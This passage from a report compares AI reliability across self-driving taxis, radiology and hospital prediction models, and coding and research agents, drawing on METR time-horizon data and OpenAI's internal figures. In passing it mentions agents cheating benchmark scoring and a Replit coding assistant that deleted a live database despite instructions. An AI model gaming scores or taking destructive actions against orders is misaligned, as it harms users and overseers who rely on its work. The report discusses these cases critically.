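The change didn't fully work. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said nobody was hurt near the construction zone. It suspended freeway service in other states as well and filed two more recalls, but it still serves ordinary streets.

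These incidents were unlike most human error because several cars made the same mistake. When one person drives into a closed lane, the drivers behind usually don't, but cars with the same software may all misread the same cones. This problem mostly doesn't show up in crash rates until it causes crashes. Crash rates also leave out blocked junctions and most illegal passing of school buses, the reason for another recall in December 2025. A fleet can have an excellent injury record and still be too unreliable for a particular road.

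### Late success or continuing shortfall?

Self-driving cars are behind the schedule executives promised a decade ago, and the product has changed. Brooks points out that people then imagined a family car that would drive itself wherever its owner wanted. Today they can instead take a self-driving taxi within a mapped part of some cities. On ordinary streets in those areas, the taxis have become reliable enough for hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week, which is a success. They still fall short on freeways and in unusual events.

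Self-driving cars have barely begun to spread. By Brooks's figures, the United States has about 260 million cars, so Waymo's fleet makes up roughly one in 65,000. If the fleet doubled every seven months, as the number of rides has, it would still take more than five years to reach 1% of American cars, and every doubling requires factories, depots and chargers.

The business is also unproven. In California, where Waymo gave 1.5 million rides in September 2026, its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Some of this is normal, since human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares. Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo's cars were not yet economical, though he said he didn't know the company's specifics.

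People who use self-driving as a reference class for AI have to choose which event to count from. The first public driverless rides near Phoenix came 34 years after the Carnegie Mellon truck, 15 years after the first vehicles finished a DARPA race and about six years after Karpathy's perfect drive. The longest interval includes decades in which computers were bad at recognizing what was in camera images, and engineers were waiting for better methods as much as they were improving their own. Karpathy objects to saying that self-driving "took a decade", because the cars are still far from making driving licences unnecessary.

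### What carries over to software

Patel raised several objections to using self-driving cars as a guide to other AI. Their developers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which today's general models already have to some extent. He suggested that using such a model in a new field might be more like taking a working self-driving car to another city than like starting over. A car also has to react immediately, which limits the size of the model it can run, and each additional taxi requires another car, whereas another copy of a language model costs very little.

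Karpathy accepted much of this, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". He was less sure that general models understand as much as they seem to. He also argued that some software needs as many nines of reliability as driving, because one mistake in important code can expose the personal data of millions of people. He expected other uses of AI to have their own versions of the legal questions, the insurance and the people who put traffic cones on Waymos to stop them.

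What happens after a mistake matters more to the comparison than whether the product is software. A system doesn't need to be as reliable as a self-driving car if a person reads its drafts before anyone acts on them, or can restore the previous version. Asking for help is also safer in an office than on a freeway, because a program that stops and waits usually harms nobody. But a payment sent to the wrong account or a leaked database is as hard to undo as a crash. And if a change to a shared system confused a thousand agents at once, the person reviewing their work could face the same backlog as Waymo's staff did during the power cut.

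Evidence is easier to gather for software than for cars, because developers can run a huge number of tasks quickly. By RAND's reasoning, 30,000 independent tasks without a failure would show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000. A popular product could handle that many in a day, but someone would have to check whether each task had succeeded. That can be harder than detecting a car crash, which is usually obvious, because an error in a contract may go unnoticed for years.

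## Radiology and hospital prediction: accurate models in slow institutions

Reading medical scans once looked much easier to automate than driving because the images are already digital, nobody needs an answer within a fraction of a second, and developers can check a model's answers against biopsies or expert panels. Models soon beat radiologists on some tests scored this way. Yet the United States has more radiologists than it did ten years ago, and they earn more.

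### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. In a slightly paraphrased version from a forum thread, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, he adds that it might take ten years, but that there were already plenty of radiologists. Those ten years end in November 2026. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down.

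The economist Joshua Gans was there and recalls that nobody on stage objected. He now separates Hinton's prediction about reading scans, which was within Hinton's expertise, from Hinton's advice about training radiologists, which also depended on what else radiologists do and how hospitals work.

In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, as AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

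This correction does more to justify the prediction than the advice. American radiologists train for five or six years, so a hospital that closed its programme in 2016 would have had no newly qualified radiologists from about 2022, in the middle of a shortage.

### What happened to radiologists

Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that by September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, about three-quarters of all medical AI devices. By one 2024 estimate, however, only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and in a 2025 survey only 19% of respondents who had started to pilot or deploy it reported a high degree of success.

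The number of active radiologists grew by about 10% in ten years. Residency programmes offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025. Mousa puts average pay that year at $520,000, up 48% since 2015, and Quiroz-Gutierrez cites another survey that puts it at $571,000. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

Americans have grown older and more of them have health insurance, which would have increased the number of scans even without AI, so these figures don't show that AI created the demand. But if AI reduced the need for radiologists, other causes more than offset the reduction.

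### One finding at a time

Most radiology models detect a single finding in one kind of image, such as nodules in a chest CT scan. To cover even a modest part of a day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of American scans.

Running many narrow models together also multiplies false alarms. Suppose a hospital runs 30 models on every scan, and each wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. If the errors are independent, 79% of healthy patients will get at least one false alarm.

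An AI that read scans perfectly would still do only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI took over all image interpretation and the number of scans stayed the same, hospitals would need 36% fewer hours from radiologists. That would be a large cut, but it wouldn't end the profession, and a 56% increase in scans would cancel it out.

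The 36% figure is probably too low for many radiologists today. A reader commenting on Mousa's article pointed out that many now work remotely and do almost nothing but read scans. Jeff Chang, who later co-founded a company that sells AI to radiologists, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. Automating scan reading would come much closer to replacing jobs like these.

### From the test to the clinic

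A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply its training data. Hospitals use different scanners and record information differently. Of the 2024 models whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at only one hospital. Developers also tend to leave out blurred images and ambiguous diagnoses, so they test their models mostly on easy cases. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

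Doctors' reactions to software matter too. The FDA approved an early kind of computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, after trials in which doctors did better with it. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began to pay extra for it in 2001, and by 2010 clinics were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 43 clinics found that the seven that had adopted it did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a separate experiment, specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group without prompts found 68%. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that an image without a prompt was clear.

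American medicine adopted a disappointing tool quickly, encouraged by an extra Medicare payment of $7 per mammogram. Medicare stopped the payment in 2018.

### Signatures, insurance and demand

For newer models, by contrast, payment rules discourage use without a doctor. Medicare and Medicaid (the public insurer for people with low incomes) pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The FDA also requires much more of software that works alone than of software that assists a doctor, and developers need a new approval if they retrain an approved model.

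Malpractice insurers are also wary. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of malpractice payouts, and a faulty program could repeat the same error in many patients, much as several Waymos misread the same cones. Standard contracts now often exclude diagnoses that software makes without a physician. Gans observes that insurers are responding to a real risk, not to regulation.

Autonomous AI is still possible under these rules. The developer of IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye damage without a doctor reading the image, achieved this by choosing a narrow task and agreeing to pay for errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in a trial with 900 people, the software caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. It accepts only adults with no earlier diagnosis of the condition, and it has to reject poor photographs and refer those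 patients to a specialist. The developer covers damages from the software's mistakes if the clinic follows these conditions.

Faster reading can also lead to more scans. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, while hospitals were making the same change. Results came back sooner, so doctors ordered scans they would once have done without. In the example above, a 60% increase would be just enough to offset the loss of all interpretation work. Scanners also improved over those years, so faster reading can't explain the whole increase.

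### A screening trial in Sweden

The strongest evidence for AI in this field comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's public breast screening programme. About 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them to check.

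Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for radiologists without AI, and did 44% less reading. Having one radiologist read each mammogram instead of two would have cut reading by 50%, so nearly nine in ten mammograms must have had only one reader.

Extra detections can include cancers that would never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but AI is unlikely to have raised the rate by more than about 18%. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how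 many women were treated unnecessarily.

The setting suited AI because Sweden already had two radiologists read each mammogram. The software could take over most of the second readings while a human still looked at every image. Where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, the same software saves no readings unless it works alone.

Good evidence also takes years to gather. The trial began in April 2021 and its final results came out in January 2026, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). That is almost as long as the five years Hinton first predicted AI would need to outperform radiologists.

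### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals were much faster to adopt a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill quickly. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high.

Evaluators usually judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

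In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

Part of the gap came from what Epic had trained the model to predict. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing records and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. The model's inputs also included antibiotics, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

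Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital:

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |

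The model did no better than guessing before doctors had acted, which is when a warning would help most. Early predictions use less data, which may explain some of the drop. Michigan may also have been a hard place to test the model, because it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

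Epic released a second version in 2022. It relies less on antibiotic orders, and Epic recommends that hospitals train it on their own data, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The AUCs were only slightly lower for predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. So the flaw was largely fixable, but at a setting that catches 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients still don't have sepsis. In August 2025, nearly three years after the new version came out, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old one.

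A mediocre predictor can still be useful if it prompts staff to act. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see Epic's alerts. This is one hospital system's account of its own study, but the study measured patient outcomes, which the AUC does not.

Two advantages unrelated to accuracy probably explain why Epic's model spread faster than the radiology models. It came from a supplier that hospitals already used, and it produced only an alert, leaving the doctor responsible.

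### Would general models remove the barriers?

Radiology models may not stay narrow. A general model could do far more of a radiologist's job by looking for many findings in many kinds of scan, drafting the report and answering questions from other doctors. Models trained on data from many hospitals might also lose less accuracy at new ones. A forecaster who extends the trend of the last ten years could therefore be too pessimistic.

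But a broader model is harder to test, because evaluators need enough cases of every finding, including the rare ones. It also doesn't change who is liable when a diagnosis is wrong.

Few trials have tested general models so far. Sánchez found only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used written cases instead of patients or scans, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Still, the result suggests that a doctor's involvement could eventually make some diagnoses less accurate, which would weaken the case for requiring a doctor's signature.

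Some hospital managers already want to change the rules. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said AI could replace a great many radiologists now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an opinion piece from a company that sells AI to radiologists, disputes this. If insurers and regulators agreed with Katz, adoption could be much faster than it has been.

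### What a forecaster could have asked in 2016

Hinton's forecast was about when AI would read scans better than people. Forecasting what would happen to radiologists also required asking which of their tasks AI would do, which hospitals would use it, and who would be liable for its mistakes.

People could have answered much of this at the time. The book *Prediction Machines*, by Gans and his co-authors, examined radiologists' work and listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing the image and overruling the machine. It left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles.

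A forecaster who asked the same questions about content moderation would have predicted much faster automation. Mousa reports that machines make 94% of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. The work needs no licence, and wrongly removing a post usually does the company very little harm.

The survival of radiologists seems less reassuring for other workers than Gans thinks. Gans finds it reassuring because radiology was a job at clear risk. But as a reader of Mousa's article pointed out, regulation and payment rules protect radiologists but not software developers.

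## Coding and research agents: how far capability runs ahead of reliability

Programming should be one of the first skilled office jobs in which AI becomes practical, because it has few of the barriers that slowed AI in radiology and its results are often easy to check and undo. Developers already use coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little help, and AI companies use them in their own research. These agents can sometimes complete tasks that would take a person a day or more, but they are reliable only on much shorter ones.

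### How METR measures time horizons

The evaluation group METR tracks agents by their time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It measures how difficult the task is, not how long the agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

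METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to work as fast as they could, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from its own quality checks. The AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring.

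METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, and h is the 50% horizon, the fitted probability of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 33% of four-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve relates success to the logarithm of human time. Doubling a task's length therefore reduces the odds of success by the same factor whether the task takes minutes or hours.

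An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chance on each task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the horizon it first measured for OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

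In March 2025 *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists later estimates: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). By these figures, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and every three to four months after that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would mean eightfold growth each year.

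### Why the newest horizons are uncertain

METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the newest agents complete many of the longest ones. Since May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

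METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from about 5 hours to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers more than a year of progress. The time humans need for the longest tasks is also uncertain. Of the 31 long tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January, only five had measured human times, and the rest had estimates.

Progress may be as fast as it looks despite this uncertainty. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally either.

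The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their current level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. METR averages only successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between workers would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, so the growth rate stays the same.

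One possible error would change the growth rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best workers, it would underestimate how long those tasks take relative to the easy ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. The reanalysis is a forum post by one pseudonymous writer, with code written almost entirely by AI, so it needs checking.

In METR's November 2026 evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR has added more open-ended tasks and tasks it estimates would take people far longer, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Longer tasks let METR measure longer horizons, but paying several experts to spend weeks on each task is expensive, so the human completion times will probably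 rely increasingly on estimates.

### From half the time to 99 times in 100

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, calls 50% success a low bar and argues that a graph of 50% horizons doesn't address reliability at all. He points out that the existing tasks would still be hard enough to test new models if METR demanded 80% or 95% success.

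The half-life model, based on Toby Ord's assumption of a constant risk of failure per minute, offers a simple way to translate a 50% horizon into a more demanding one. If an agent's 50% horizon is h, the probability of getting through a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). The horizon for a success rate s is then h × log₂(1/s). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, this gives the following results:

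| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length | Time until this horizon reaches 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 5 h 9 min | 7 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2 h 26 min | 11 months |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 14 min | 2 years |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 83 seconds | just over 3 years |

The last column assumes that every horizon doubles every four months. The 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so closing that gap takes 6.1 doublings, or about two years. Each further nine requires a horizon ten times longer, which takes about 13 months. That is faster than the 20 to 30 months per nine that Karpathy's recollections of Tesla imply.

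We can check the model against METR's 80% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists both of METR's figures for GPT-5, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 4 hours. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are METR's original estimates, from an earlier set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under the half-life model |
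|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at least 5 h 9 min |

The measured 80% horizon is in every case shorter than a constant risk of failure per minute would predict, and for Opus 4.5 it is less than a third as long. One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon, and an agent may also be unable to do some ten-minute tasks. If so, its success rate on short tasks will be lower than a constant risk would imply.

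The choice of curve matters even more at 99%. For Opus 4.5, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while extending METR's own curve through the 50% and 80% points gives 7 seconds. Neither figure is reliable, because METR has too few very short tasks to measure success at that level. METR gives this as a reason for not publishing a 99% horizon, and adds that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the scoring program wrongly rejected good work on 2% of tasks, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

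The two-year estimate therefore depends heavily on which curve is right. Extending METR's curve for Opus 4.5 gives a gap between the 50% and 99% horizons of a factor of about 2,600, which would take nearly four years to close. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon really is 16 hours, its gap is a factor of 99, which would take a little over two years to close.

All of these estimates assume that horizons at high success rates grow as fast as the 50% horizon. METR expects them to, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar. Individual models can depart from this pattern, though. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes. Mythos Preview then had a much longer 80% horizon.

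A better method could also bring the date forward. Under the half-life model, an agent that learned to catch and repair three-quarters of its fatal mistakes would have a quarter of the risk per minute, so all of its horizons would be four times longer. If horizons double every four months, that gain equals eight months of progress. Some of the past trend may already come from agents getting better at repairing their mistakes, so adding the full gain to the trend could count some of it twice.

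### Running the same agent again

Time horizons combine how capable an agent is with how reliable it is. Rabanser and colleagues (see the opening section) used 12 measures to separate the two. They gave each model 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated customer service tasks. The customer service benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but they excluded 24 in which another group had found errors.

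The researchers ran every task five times and turned off deliberate randomness where a model allowed it. To test robustness, they reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work, and had a language model check the records for broken rules.

Agents that could solve a task often failed on another run. They tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order. Their computing use also varied a lot, especially on the research tasks, so a company would have trouble predicting its bill.

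An agent's reported confidence can help a supervisor decide which results to check. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks for which it reports 70% confidence. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of all tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help the supervisor choose what to check. To be useful for that, confidence has to be higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. Discrimination generally improved in customer service tasks but not in research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

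Most of the agents' rule violations were not severe, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Their finding that reliability has improved much less than accuracy is important, but part of the lag may come from how they measure it. An older agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest would score a perfect 1 for consistency of outcomes. If a newer agent still always solved the first half and also solved the others half the time, accuracy would rise from 50% to 75% but consistency would fall to 0.5, although no user would prefer the older agent. A model that is learning to solve harder tasks will probably solve them only sometimes at first.

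That can't explain the whole lag, because consistency of outcomes makes up only a ninth of the overall score. Outside readers also found a mistake in how an earlier version of the paper calculated it. The revised paper corrects the mistake and still finds that reliability lags.

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that agents will become reliable without separate work as models improve, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. They agree that this is true of a perfectly accurate agent, but reply that agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep writing harder tests as the old ones become too easy. Their reply is sound for benchmarks, but an employer may have a job that doesn't get harder every year, and growing capability could eventually make agents reliable at it.

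### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks are neater than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of the differences: a program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other people or agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. METR also notes that its contractors lacked the background knowledge of someone who already works on the project, and it compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee.

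OpenAI has published figures for real assignments. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, the company estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid progress, but in October agents still failed on more than half of the tasks in both groups. For comparison, METR estimated a 50% success rate for Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, on tasks of at least 16 hours.

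We can roughly estimate horizons for OpenAI's work by treating the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fitting a curve like METR's to each month's success rates. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

The 80% estimates extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the table, so they deserve little weight on their own. But Naam, who analyses OpenAI's data in more detail, also puts the 80% horizon there at 16 minutes and finds that it grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. When he extrapolates METR's 80% results to newer models, he gets horizons of six to nine hours. He concludes that the benchmark overstates what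 agents can do in real research by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google.

Much of this gap may come from how METR times people. Naam says an expert in the relevant field might finish a METR task up to ten times faster than METR's contractors did. If so, the remaining gap is a factor of three or four. The extrapolation could also be wrong, because METR hadn't tested the newer models that Naam compares.

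Success on real work also depends on the instructions and tools an agent is given. If 15% of assignments are too vague to complete or rely on broken tools, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam raised his figure for OpenAI to allow for this, though nobody outside the company can check whether he raised it by the right amount. As researchers come to trust agents, they may also give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

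Agents' success rates vary greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. Between August and October, they completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). They did worst, at 25%, on code for the systems that run finished models. Developers can test such code automatically, so the availability of a test doesn't by itself make a task easy for an agent.

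OpenAI's researchers value the agents despite these failures. In a company survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. When asked separately about staff, the median answer was 40% of the team. Survey answers don't always match behavior, but the researchers also use the agents heavily. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up 62% in a month, and the top 10% of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

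These figures measure use, not scientific progress, and OpenAI collected them about tools it sells. But it would be unlikely to publish a 25% success rate if it only wanted to advertise its agents.

### Giving agents a research project

Most of OpenAI's tasks are pieces of a project that a person is directing. METR has tested what agents achieve when they have to find an improvement themselves, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps since May 2024.

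METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then had six AI models work on the contest independently, starting from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs.

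Careful checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR summarizes such results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than the person only below that budget. METR's estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300.

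The best agents could therefore compete with people on small budgets but couldn't keep finding improvements as they spent more. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be used, though many weren't very original. METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain. If gains have become harder to find as the record has fallen, each 1% improvement would now cost people more than $2,500, and the comparison would understate how well the agents did.

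The speedrun suits agents because they can test every idea by timing a run, and because human contestants also spend most of their time on ideas that fail. GPT-5's false progress shows that a single timing can still be misleading.

Agents have done worse on research where success depends on judgement. For its November evaluation, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. METR also found the models worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of Rabanser's co-authors, welcomed the more creative tests and said the results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. METR's staff may have unusually high standards for tests of AI, since designing them is their job, but an AI researcher needs the same kind of judgement.

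### What tests and supervision make possible

GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks show how much difference a good automatic test can make. About a third of the tasks gave mixed results. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on those, always succeeds on another third and never succeeds on the rest. Someone who runs it once on each task completes 50% of them. Someone who runs it six times on each task and keeps any attempt that passes a perfect test completes 66%. A user who needs all six runs to succeed can rely on it for only 34% of the tasks.

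The same model can look quite reliable or very unreliable, depending on whether its user can recognize a good result. But retrying doesn't help with the third of tasks that the model never solves, so a person has to step in or wait for a better model.

A person can also do the checking. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and the researcher needs half an hour to check its work. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task from scratch. On average, the researcher then spends 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 hours, or about 2 hours 7 minutes, which saves almost an hour. If the agent succeeds only 25% of the time, the researcher saves 15 minutes.

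In general, an agent saves its supervisor time if the share of the job's time spent on checking is lower than the agent's success rate. At a 46% success rate, the researcher in this example saves time if checking takes less than 1 hour 23 minutes. The real saving can be larger, because a failed attempt often contains something useful, or smaller, because the researcher may miss a mistake and lose time to it later. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain errors that take a lot of correcting.

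This rule helps explain why coding agents became popular despite failing so often. A developer can check many changes in minutes by running tests the team wrote years earlier. The rule also suggests that better tests and clearer instructions could extend the use of agents even if the models stopped improving, just as Waymo's remote staff let its cars operate even though the cars can't handle every situation.

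Agents that save time don't necessarily save money, though. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day, which would pay for 16 hours of work at METR's assumed $150 an hour. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and its researchers probably cost more than $150 an hour. But a firm paying list prices would need agents to do a lot of useful work to justify using them so heavily.

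Automatic tests also check only what their writers thought to include. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using a scoring program. Code can pass every test and still be hard for other people to understand or change. If nobody notices, later changes to the program may take longer and use up the time the team saved.

Tests and reviewers also help much less once an agent's work has taken effect. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite being told not to.

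## Safety by a date: forecasts of when advanced AI can be trusted

The Replit assistant that deleted a database had the skill to do its job but disobeyed an instruction. Getting AI systems to act as people intend is called "alignment", and failures of alignment can cause more damage as systems become more capable. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the hardest version of the problem.

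### OpenAI's four-year deadline

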